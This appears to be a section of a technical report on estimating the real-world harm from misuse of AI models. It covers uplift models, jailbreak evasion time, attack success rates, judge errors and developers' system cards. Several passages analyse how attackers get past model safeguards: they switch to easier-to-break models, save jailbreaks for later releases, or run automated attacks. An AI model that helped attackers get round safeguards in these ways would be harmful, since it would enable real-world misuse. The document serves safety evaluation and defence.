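Tran-Truong and Le suggest comparing the measured pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power k. If pass^k is much higher, the attempts share causes of success or failure. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the difficulty of the task or something about the test itself, such as a server fault that affects every run launched at the same time. To look for problems with the test, Zhao compared METR runs launched together with runs launched at different times. Across all models, Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement between runs launched together, but in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the method detected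 it at most 13% of the time. Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading attempts over different days and accounts, and by testing multi-step tasks as complete runs.

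## Turning success probability into expected harm

To turn a probability of success into expected harm, an evaluator needs to know how many people will try, how much harm each success would do, and how often the same people would succeed without the model. For one type of attack,

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success.

An attempt now means a person's whole project, which may take months and hundreds of requests, so the chance of success is the chance of completing all of it.

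The harm that a model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the difference as

(N_AI × P_AI × h_AI) − (N_0 × P_0 × h_0),

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance of success and h the harm per success. The zeros mark the baseline, meaning what would happen without AI. They calculate the difference for each type of attack and add up the results. For example, suppose a model raises the number of attempts from 80 to 100 a year and the chance of success from 2% to 5%, while each success does $2 million of damage. Expected harm is $10 million with the model and $3.2 million without it, so the model adds $6.8 million a year.

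### The uplift model

Safeguards rarely make a task impossible. More often they make it slower, and some attackers give up. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues therefore treats the chance of success as a function of time. It has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Average damage per success | Expert judgement |
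| f(t) | How the time that attackers are willing to invest is distributed | Expert judgement |
| s_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t, with no model | Expert judgement |
| s_pre(t) | The same chance with the model and no safeguards | Expert judgement and capability tests |
| Q | Requests per day that an attacker makes to the unguarded model | Expert judgement and capability tests |
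| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled | Red-team cost curves |

Compliance enters the model through E(r), and conditional success through s_pre(t). In each situation, the risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt.

The integral multiplies the share of attackers who spend each amount of time by their chance of success, and adds up the results. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model.

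The paper's equation for the risk with no model contains a misprint. It uses s_pre(t), the curve for the unguarded model, although Clymer and colleagues define s_none(t) for this purpose and use it in no other equation. As printed, the formula would subtract the risk of the unguarded model from the risk of the guarded one. The uplift could then never be positive, since safeguards only add time. The intended form is

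risk with no model = a × D × ∫ s_none(t) f(t) dt.

The remaining equation gives the success curve for the guarded model:

s_post(r/Q + E(r)) = s_pre(r/Q).

Making r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time the attacker needs to get the same answers but don't change the chance of success once the attacker has them, so each point on the curve moves E(r) days later and stays at the same height.

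### A worked case

An attacker needs answers to 40 requests and can use two a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. Without the model, the same project would take 80 days. Attackers who finish succeed 10% of the time, and those who stop early always fail.

Patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so the share of attackers who last at least t days is e^(−t/20). With 50 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the results are:

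| | Days needed | Share who last | Successes per year | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80 | 1.8% | 0.09 | $9 million |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 37% | 1.84 | $184 million |
| Model with safeguards | 60 | 5.0% | 0.25 | $25 million |

The safeguards triple the time needed and reduce the risk about sevenfold. But $9 million of the harm would happen anyway. Subtracting it gives an uplift of $175 million without safeguards and $16 million with them, an elevenfold reduction.

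The formula can also produce a negative uplift. If evasion took 80 days instead of 40, the guarded route would take 100 days and the expected harm would be $3 million, less than with no model. Real attackers would then take the 80-day route without the model, so an evaluator should treat a negative uplift as zero.

The number of attempts and the distribution of how long people persist must cover the same set of projects. Clymer and colleagues count a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, and half of the people in this example give up before then. If all 50 attempts are projects that lasted more than two weeks, 74% of them last 20 days and 10% last 60 days. The safeguards still reduce the risk sevenfold, but every figure for expected harm doubles.

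#### How much depends on patience

The sevenfold reduction comes from the assumed distribution of patience, which experts have to estimate with little data. Other plausible distributions give much smaller reductions:

| Distribution of patience | Last 20 days | Last 60 days | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 20 days | 37% | 5.0% | 7.4-fold |
| Exponential, mean 60 days | 72% | 37% | 1.9-fold |
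| Long-tailed, mean 20 days | 25% | 6.3% | 4-fold |

In the long-tailed case, the share of attackers who last at least t days is 1/(1 + t/20)^2. Average patience is the same as in the worked case, but a few attackers keep going for a very long time, and delay does little to stop them.

Evasion time also varies between attackers. Suppose half of them get a working jailbreak immediately and the other half need 80 days to find one. The average is still 40 days, but the share who finish is about 19%, nearly four times the 5% in the worked case. Using the average evasion time in the formula would therefore underestimate harm, because it misses the attackers who evade quickly and cause most of the harm. An evaluator should instead calculate the share who finish from each tester's evasion times, then average the shares.

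A published jailbreak also helps people who have already started. In Clymer and colleagues' simulations, an attacker keeps their progress and continues at the speed an unguarded model would allow. In the worked case, an attacker 30 days into the 60-day project has done the equivalent of 10 days of unguarded work, if the evasion time is spread evenly. A jailbreak published that day cuts the remaining time from 30 days to 10 and raises the chance of lasting to the end from 22% to 61%.

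### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model:

1. An attacker has to spend at least two weeks to succeed.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers send the guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send the unguarded one.
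6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose inputs so that any error from each one overstates risk. This is easier to do for some assumptions than for others.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters least. The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual probabilities whether or not the attempts are related, so dependence alone doesn't change expected harm, though it does make very bad years more likely. If one attacker shares a jailbreak with others, the others' evasion times fall, which changes an input to the calculation.

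A fixed number of requests per day suits a novice who asks a question, spends the day acting on the answer and returns with another. It is much less suitable for automated attacks. The outside firm that tested Claude Fable 5.1 sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. A developer can allow for such attacks by setting Q high, but needs to know what value to use.

Attackers will also probably adapt their requests to the safeguards. If one step is heavily guarded, they can look for the information for that step elsewhere and use the model for the rest. Their project would then take less time than the formula predicts, so the estimated risk would be too low.

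The weakest assumption is probably that the model affects only the time needed. An easier task could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a capable model could help them choose more valuable targets. These increases multiply, so if a model raises the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success by 20% each, expected harm rises by a factor of 1.2^4, or about 2.1. A calculation that changed only the chance of success would give 1.2.

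Some protective measures work outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues treat these as reducing D or the chance of success. In the worked case, halving D would cut the uplift from $16 million to $8 million and halve the harm that happens without AI. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes their approach as one way to connect safeguard tests to risk, and lists building society's resilience as an alternative to relying on safeguards.

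### Models that let more factors change

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities where each quantity's probability distribution depends on those linked to it. AI can change four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each tactic the attack requires, such as getting into the network and moving through it, given success at the previous tactic.

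They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate all the factors for a world without useful AI. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the answers came from a language model playing the roles of five experts. Random sampling from the resulting distributions gave a range for annual losses.

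In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses. No single factor was the main cause across the scenarios, which is evidence against the assumption that AI affects risk only through time. The sizes of the increases are much less certain. In the one scenario where both human experts and the language model gave estimates, the experts predicted far larger increases, some more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

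Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of these calculations by assuming that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. They suggest that a later version could include the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access as a multiplier. They omitted it because frontier models were still prone to jailbreaking.

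Where an evaluator puts that factor makes a large difference. Suppose a type of attack causes $100 million of harm a year without AI and would cause $250 million if every attacker had full access to the model. If only 20% of them get access, expected harm is

$100 million + 0.20 × ($250 million − $100 million) = $130 million.

Multiplying the whole $250 million by 0.20 would give $50 million, but this would wrongly assume that the safeguards prevented crimes that never involved the model. Each scenario also needs its own factor, because a state intelligence agency is more likely than an amateur to get past the safeguards.

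#### Safeguards as a single multiplier

Anterola and colleagues do include safeguards, as part of an *exposure scalar*, which is the AI-enabled harm under a given form of release relative to the harm if anyone could use the model through a public interface. The scalar is 1 for the public interface. Restricting the model to vetted users lowers the scalar, and publishing the weights can raise it above 1.

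When applied to cyberattacks with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the method shows that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, so it is only a rough benchmark for an annual total.

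The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The required exposure would be about 7.5% at the low end of that interval and 0.75% at the high end. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues regard as a lower bound. A 1% increase in harm would be $5 billion on the $500 billion baseline and $166 million on the FBI's.

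They chose the other inputs, including the exposure scalars, for illustration, and describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, not as evidence that any existing safeguards achieve it. Under the uplift model, if the attackers in the worked case had no alternative to the AI model, reducing exposure to 1.5% would require about 84 days of evasion, because e^(−84/20) is 0.015.

### Scores that leave out more of the calculation

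Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimate expected casualties from biological and chemical attacks. They break a model's instructions into steps, estimate each step's chance of success from the most similar items in a reference data set, and multiply the chances together. Multiplying the result by the average casualties in past attacks gives the MOCET score, the expected casualties per attempt. They also calculate a cumulative score by multiplying the MOCET score by the number of attempts per year.

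Kim and Potluri tested a small open model whose makers had reduced its guardrails, so their score has no term for compliance. For sarin, the estimated chance of success was 0.82% and the average past attack caused 2,315 deaths and injuries. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 19. They set the number of attempts at 30 a year, the number of mass murders in FBI data for 2017, and arrived at 568 expected casualties a year.

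That total counts everyone who commits a mass murder as someone who would attempt a sarin attack with the model's help. It also doesn't subtract the harm they would cause without the model. Kim and Potluri note that shootings in the FBI data caused 18.86 casualties per incident, compared with a sarin score of 18.94. If those 30 people would otherwise have used guns, the model would add about two casualties a year instead of 568. The 2,315 figure probably includes attacks by governments, whose results a novice could not match.

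The success probabilities are uncertain too. For anthrax, the method estimated a 1.18% chance of success, while two annotators with doctoral-level training estimated 16.5%. Using their figure would raise the anthrax score from 0.58 to about 8. Kim and Potluri calculate that differences of about 10% between steps change the result by about 1%, but only if the differences cancel out. If every step's estimate were 10% too high, the estimate for a 20-step task would be 6.7 times too high. They describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It assumes that the attacker cannot check facts, ask follow-up questions or choose the best of several answers.

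#### The Expected Harm metric

Chen and colleagues, who found that a model refused costly requests more reliably than easy ones, define a metric called Expected Harm:

Expected Harm = severity × P(execution | model response).

Execution means that the user carries out the instructions in the real world. Multiplying p and q by the probability of execution is useful when q measures only whether the answer is correct, because many people could not act on a correct answer. If q was measured on people completing the whole task, it already includes execution, and multiplying by this probability would count the difficulty twice.

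The metric is harder to use as a number. It relies on a language model's ratings of severity and execution cost, which run from 1 to 5 in the definition. Chen and colleagues say that execution becomes less likely as execution cost rises, but they give no formula for converting cost into likelihood. The ratings are also ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

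The choice of conversion can reverse a ranking. The table compares a severe request that is moderately hard to carry out with a milder one that is easy:

| Conversion | Severity 5, cost 3 | Severity 2, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity as rated, likelihood falls evenly from 1 to 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Severity as rated, each level of cost divides likelihood by ten | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| The same likelihoods, but each level of severity is ten times as bad | 1,000 | 100 |

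An evaluator who wants an average in dollars or lives has to replace both ratings with estimates in real units. Even then, the metric measures the danger of a response the model has already given. It leaves out the chance of getting that response, whether it is correct, how many people will ask for it, and what they could do without it.

The five constructions treat the main terms as follows:

| | Number of attempts | Safeguards | Chance of success | Harm per success | Baseline |
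|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Fixed | Evasion time | Rises with time invested | Fixed average | Subtracted |
| Anterola and colleagues | AI can raise it | Exposure scalar | Product of attack phases | Fixed in the main calculation | Subtracted |
| Murray and colleagues | AI can change it | Left out | Product of tactics | AI can change it | Estimated for comparison |
| Kim and Potluri | Fixed | Left out | Product of steps | Average of past attacks | Left out |
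| Chen and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Execution only | Severity rating | Left out |

For a model with safeguards, the approach of Clymer and colleagues is the best starting point, because a red team can measure evasion time. An evaluator can remove its main weakness by giving a and D different values with and without the model, as Anterola and colleagues do in their general formula.

### Attackers who switch to another model

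These calculations consider one model at a time, but an attacker can choose between several. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of breaking frontier models varied more than a hundredfold. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that attackers blocked by one model could look for another. But the cheapest model to break may be less useful for the task, so an evaluator needs to know the total time each alternative would take.

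Suppose the attackers in the worked case can also use a weaker model, which needs 30 days of work and one day of evasion. The strong model takes 60 days with its safeguards, so they choose the weaker one, and 21% of them last the required 31 days. If the strong model had no safeguards, 37% would finish. Its safeguards therefore reduce the total risk by a factor of 1.7, compared with seven when the weaker model is unavailable.

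The availability of the weaker model also changes the baseline. Compared with a world without AI, that model raises the share of attackers who finish from 1.8% to 21%. If a second developer released a model with equally weak safeguards, withdrawing only one of the two would leave the share at 21%, because attackers would use the other. Each developer could therefore correctly report that its own model adds no risk. But withdrawing both would reduce the share to 5.0%, because attackers would have to use the well-guarded model.

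An evaluator should therefore calculate uplift against both baselines. Comparing a model with other available models shows what one developer can achieve alone, while comparing it with no AI shows what developers could achieve together. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies recognise that their effect on risk depends on what other developers do. In its framework, OpenAI considers the "marginal risk" of a model given what others have released, and Google DeepMind states in its own that its measures will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

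### Attackers who wait for a better model

Someone who finds a jailbreak may also save it. Using it makes it more likely that the developer will notice and patch it, while a later model might make it more valuable. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, turns this choice into a simple formula. If a jailbreak has a half-life of h months and model capabilities double every τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

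2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first term is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, so a working jailbreak is worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two. The best waiting time is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative.

The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. At that rate, waiting makes sense if the jailbreak's half-life is more than about three months. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months. It then has a 47% chance of still working but would be worth four times as much, so its expected value is about 1.9 times what it is today.

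The post has no data on how many attackers behave this way. The formula also leaves out reasons to act sooner, such as a need for money or the fear that a rival will use the same jailbreak first. But even a few patient attackers would make observed misuse a poor guide to how strong the safeguards are. In the uplift model, an attacker with a saved jailbreak has an evasion time near zero on the day a new model comes out. In the worked case, if 10% of attackers had a saved jailbreak, the share who finish would rise from 5.0% to 8.2%.

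### Harms that need only a few requests

The uplift model works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks. The equations show why it works badly when a few answers are enough. If attackers need only one answer and their patience averages 20 days, safeguards that take a day to evade deter only about 5% of them.

For such harms, counting attempts at the request is more informative than measuring time. Suppose 1,000 people a year each try a request up to 50 times, and each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a working answer they can recognise. If the tries are independent, each person has a 4.9% chance of getting such an answer, so about 49 people a year would get one. An evaluator would then multiply that number by the share who can carry out the instructions and by the harm per success, and subtract the harm the same people would have caused without the model.

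Test requests are also harder to choose when many short routes lead to the same kind of harm, because a test set can't include them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or that closely resemble harmless work. If testers can't get the model to help with those, they probably can't get it to help with the rest. The developer still has to show, by experiment or expert judgement, that the chosen tasks are the easiest to get past the safeguards.

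## Checking and reporting the estimate

Repeated attempts magnify measurement errors as well as risk. An error too small to notice in a single-attempt test can dominate the result after 1,000 attempts and distort the estimate of harm.

### Judge errors over many attempts

Let f be the chance that a judge wrongly flags a harmless response. False flags accumulate over repeated attempts, so an f of 1 in 1,000 gives a model that never complies an ASR@1000 of about 63%. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an error rate of 1% produces false successes on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

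Missed successes distort the estimate much less. If p is 1% and the judge misses one real success in five, ASR@1 falls to 0.8%, but ASR@1000 is still above 99.9%. For large N, an evaluator should therefore prefer a strict judge, even if it misses some real successes.

Keeping false successes to 5% of requests over 1,000 attempts requires the judge's false-positive rate, f, to be below about 1 in 20,000. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly 60,000 harmless responses judged without an error, so having a person check the flags is much less work. In a test with 100 requests and 1,000 attempts at each, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses raises only about 100 false flags. The test shouldn't stop at a request's first flag, though, because if that flag is false, any later real success would be missed.

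For single-attempt rates, an evaluator can correct the result. If the judge catches a share t of real successes, then

measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (measured rate − f)/(t − f).

Both t and f can differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models both truly comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on the first model, and catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The correction gives 50% for both. An evaluator therefore has to measure t and f separately for each model and attack, because a single accuracy figure is not enough.

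### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts at a request and all of them fail. If p were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is therefore roughly 1%. If p is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The same thing happens with any number of attempts, because the limit is by definition the p at which that many attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. So even if every test attempt fails, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did may still be likely to succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is at most 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, or roughly 17,500 for an attacker who makes 300.

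The upper limit is not a best guess. After 300 failures, an evaluator who started by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate about a 50% chance of at least one success in another 300 attempts. An evaluator with good reason to expect a low p would give a lower estimate.

What the testers can conclude also depends on how they spread their attempts across requests. If they make ten attempts at each of 30 requests and all 300 fail, the average p is probably below about 1%. But for any one request, ten failures are compatible with a p as high as 26%.

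### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and if each test measures its quantity accurately. Published rates often fail one of these conditions because studies differ in their judges, numbers of attempts, sets of requests and threat models.

The choice of judge alone can reverse a ranking of attacks. In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. The same attack ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for review had only restated the request in English. The stricter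 judge was probably more accurate, but nobody had validated it for this test.

Changing the number of responses allowed can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On the same model and with the same judge, the DeepInception attack scored 32% with one response per request, while a rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both attacks could use up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

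Chouldechova and colleagues found a larger mismatch in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, where one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output increased. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% in about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, but a jailbreak's score clearly means little unless it is compared with the plain request's score over as many attempts.

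Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about misuse.

A threat model specifies what counts as success, which requests an attacker would make, and what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who can switch between settings of an attack is more dangerous than one limited to a single setting. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 settings of one attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The best setting worked on 17% of the requests and the average setting on 2.7%, but for 43% of the requests, at least one of the 36 settings worked. The paper recommends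 reporting all three figures.

The 43% is not directly comparable with the 17%, because it comes from 36 attempts per request rather than one. A fair comparison would require running the best setting 36 times on each request. Also, a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would record at least one false success on 30% of requests over 36 attempts, so even a small error rate could account for much of the 43%.

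### Carrying the uncertainty through to harm

Consider a harm for which an attacker needs one good answer. Testers get 3 compliant responses in 1,000 attempts, so p is about 0.3%. In a separate trial, 24 of 40 people complete the task with the unguarded model's help, so q is 60%. Experts estimate that 50 people a year will try (a), that 2% of them would succeed without the model (b), and that each success does $10 million of harm (h). Each attacker makes up to N = 100 attempts and uses the first compliant answer. Those who get no answer succeed as often as they would have without the model, so

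added harm = a × [1 − (1 − p)^N] × (q − b) × h,

which comes to about $75 million a year. Varying one input at a time shows which matters most. The ranges for p and q are 95% confidence intervals, and the others are expert judgements.

| Input | Range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance per attempt, p | 0.06–0.87% | $17–169 million |
| Success with the model's help, q | 43–75% | $53–95 million |
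| Success without the model, b | 1–4% | $73–77 million |
| People who try each year, a | 20–125 | $30–188 million |
| Harm per success, h | $2–50 million | $15–376 million |

The estimate is most sensitive to harm per success, and red teaming cannot reduce the uncertainty in that quantity. Among the quantities the developer can measure, p affects the estimate far more than q, so the next week of testing should be spent trying to bypass the safeguards rather than recruiting more trial participants.

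It is better to estimate harm separately for different numbers of attempts per attacker than to treat that number as one more uncertain input, because it reflects the kind of attacker. The added harm is $9 million with 10 attempts and $276 million with 1,000. Reporting only the middle figure hides this more than 30-fold difference between casual and persistent attackers.

To combine the uncertainties, an evaluator can run a simulation:

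1. Draw a sample of tasks with replacement, keeping each task's p, q and harm together.
2. Draw the remaining inputs from the experts' ranges, and the judge's error rates from the results of its validation.
3. Calculate the added harm for each attacker budget.
4. Repeat several thousand times, then report the average and the middle 95% of the results.

The example has only one task, so the first step is just to draw p and q from their own distributions. If the experts' ranges follow log-normal curves, the middle 95% of results runs from just under $10 million to more than $500 million. Uncertainty about a and h alone raises the average from $75 million to about $120 million, because unusually high values add more to an average than unusually low ones remove. Expected harm is an average, so an evaluator who uses the middle value for every input will understate it.

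If the evaluator extrapolated ASR@N from a smaller test, the simulation should include the uncertainty in the fitted curve. Feng and colleagues derive confidence intervals for their method and show that the variance of the fitted parameters is inversely proportional to the number of requests. But they warn that the parameters describe only the chosen set of requests. The intervals therefore don't account for real attackers making different requests.

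### Publishing results before and after safeguards

Results with safeguards on describe the risk while the safeguards hold, and results with them off describe the risk if they fail. In 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which makes the same case as Bowen and colleagues, reviewed what developers had published. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards, from versions that rarely refused. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of R1. If a developer is unwilling to publish raw scores, the page recommends that it at least disclose whether the model crosses a preset danger threshold, and that government institutes get access to the model without safeguards.

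OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a matched pair of results on tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit. Astra completed 2.4% of them in its default form and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected defenders looser safeguards. If refusals and blocks explain the whole difference, these results imply that the default product complied with about 2.6% of the requests. Both figures are close to those for Model A, which complied 2% of the time and succeeded on 90% of the tasks it attempted. Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards in this test, so the 2.6% is not an estimate of p under attack.

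Switching off the external safeguards may not give a true "before" result, because the model itself can still refuse. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. OpenAI also published a score of 90.0%, which counts every refusal as correct. The two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so the model answered 44 questions and got 38 of them right, or 86%. Using 63.3% as q would count the refusals twice. The 90.0% score is a safe upper limit. The 86% figure is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were no harder than the others.

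### A short list for judging an estimate

A reader can learn most of what matters about someone else's estimate from six questions:

1. Do compliance and conditional success come from the same tasks?
2. How many attempts, or how much time and money, did the attacker have?
3. Did conditional success come from jailbroken answers, a helpful-only model or a substitute such as harmless questions?
4. Did the evaluator test whether compliance and success vary together, or at least give bounds?
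5. Did the evaluator subtract what attackers would achieve without the model?
6. How much harm does each kind of success do, and how does the total weight them?

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card partly passes the first question. In biology, the non-profit SecureBio found that the guarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, and that a pre-release version correctly answered 57.8% of the virology questions it attempted. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so multiplying the 17.1% that the guarded model failed to refuse by 57.8% would not give a success rate for either set.

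The cybersecurity tests match better. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine, counting the best of five attempts. On the same benchmark, previously reported jailbreaks and variations on them produced no successful exploit from the guarded model. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made with these jailbreaks. If it made one per vulnerability, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 7%.

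On the second question, the card is better than most. One of its jailbreak tests shows how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attacks grows, which is what an estimate for a persistent attacker needs. The test leaves out the production classifiers, so it should overstate compliance in the real product. It also scores answers by whether they could meaningfully help, so multiplying the result by q would count quality twice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, is less useful. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Fifty attempts at each request would break only 8.5% of requests if the same ones always succeed and the rest never do, but about 99% if every attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success.

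The card answers the third question by stating clearly which capability scores come from a helpful-only version. For the fourth, it gives no paired results by task. This omission hardly matters on ExploitBench, where success is at its ceiling and so can vary little with compliance, but it could matter a lot in biology.

The card's threat-modelling section doesn't answer the last two questions with numbers. OpenAI considers what its models add to an attacker's existing options, and describes scenarios such as an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences, but gives no number of attackers, baseline success rate or harm per success. OpenAI says its internal report contains details that it left out of the card because they might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak or a detailed attack scenario, but a much weaker reason to withhold an assumed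 number of attackers. Readers can use the card to judge whether the safeguards are strong, but not to calculate expected harm.

#### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's card for these two products reports how much effort an outside firm spent attacking Fable 5.1, in both hours and requests, and gives the source of its measure of ability. But the firm's tests and the Firefox exploits used different tasks. Anthropic's cybersecurity baseline for Fable 5.1 is its own older model, Opus 4.8. This comparison shows what the release adds to Anthropic's existing products, but not how much either model adds to what attackers could do without AI.

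### When to estimate again

An estimate needs updating when one of its inputs moves outside the range the evaluator used. The most urgent case is a new jailbreak that someone publishes or sells. In the example with p = 0.3%, a public jailbreak that works half the time would raise the added harm from $75 million to $290 million a year, even if nothing else changed. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that acts within a month of predicting that risk will exceed the limit, and before it does. They also suggest that developers practise the response in advance.

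A developer that loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms needs to measure p again, and better tools can raise q without any change to the model's weights. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card covering dots, its always-on agents, which run on the same model. Agents that can keep working between a user's messages could change both the number of attempts and the chance of completing a long task, so rates measured in chat may not apply to them. A release by another developer can also change the baseline.

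Evaluators also make mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that the published runs did not yet include. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark in September after finding a configuration error. Neither correction concerned misuse, but a similar error in a judge or a test set would require a new estimate.

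A developer should set these triggers before release, based on the inputs that most affect the result. Triggers can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. To limit this, the developer can recalculate whenever an input changes but restrict access only if the new range crosses a limit it has already published.
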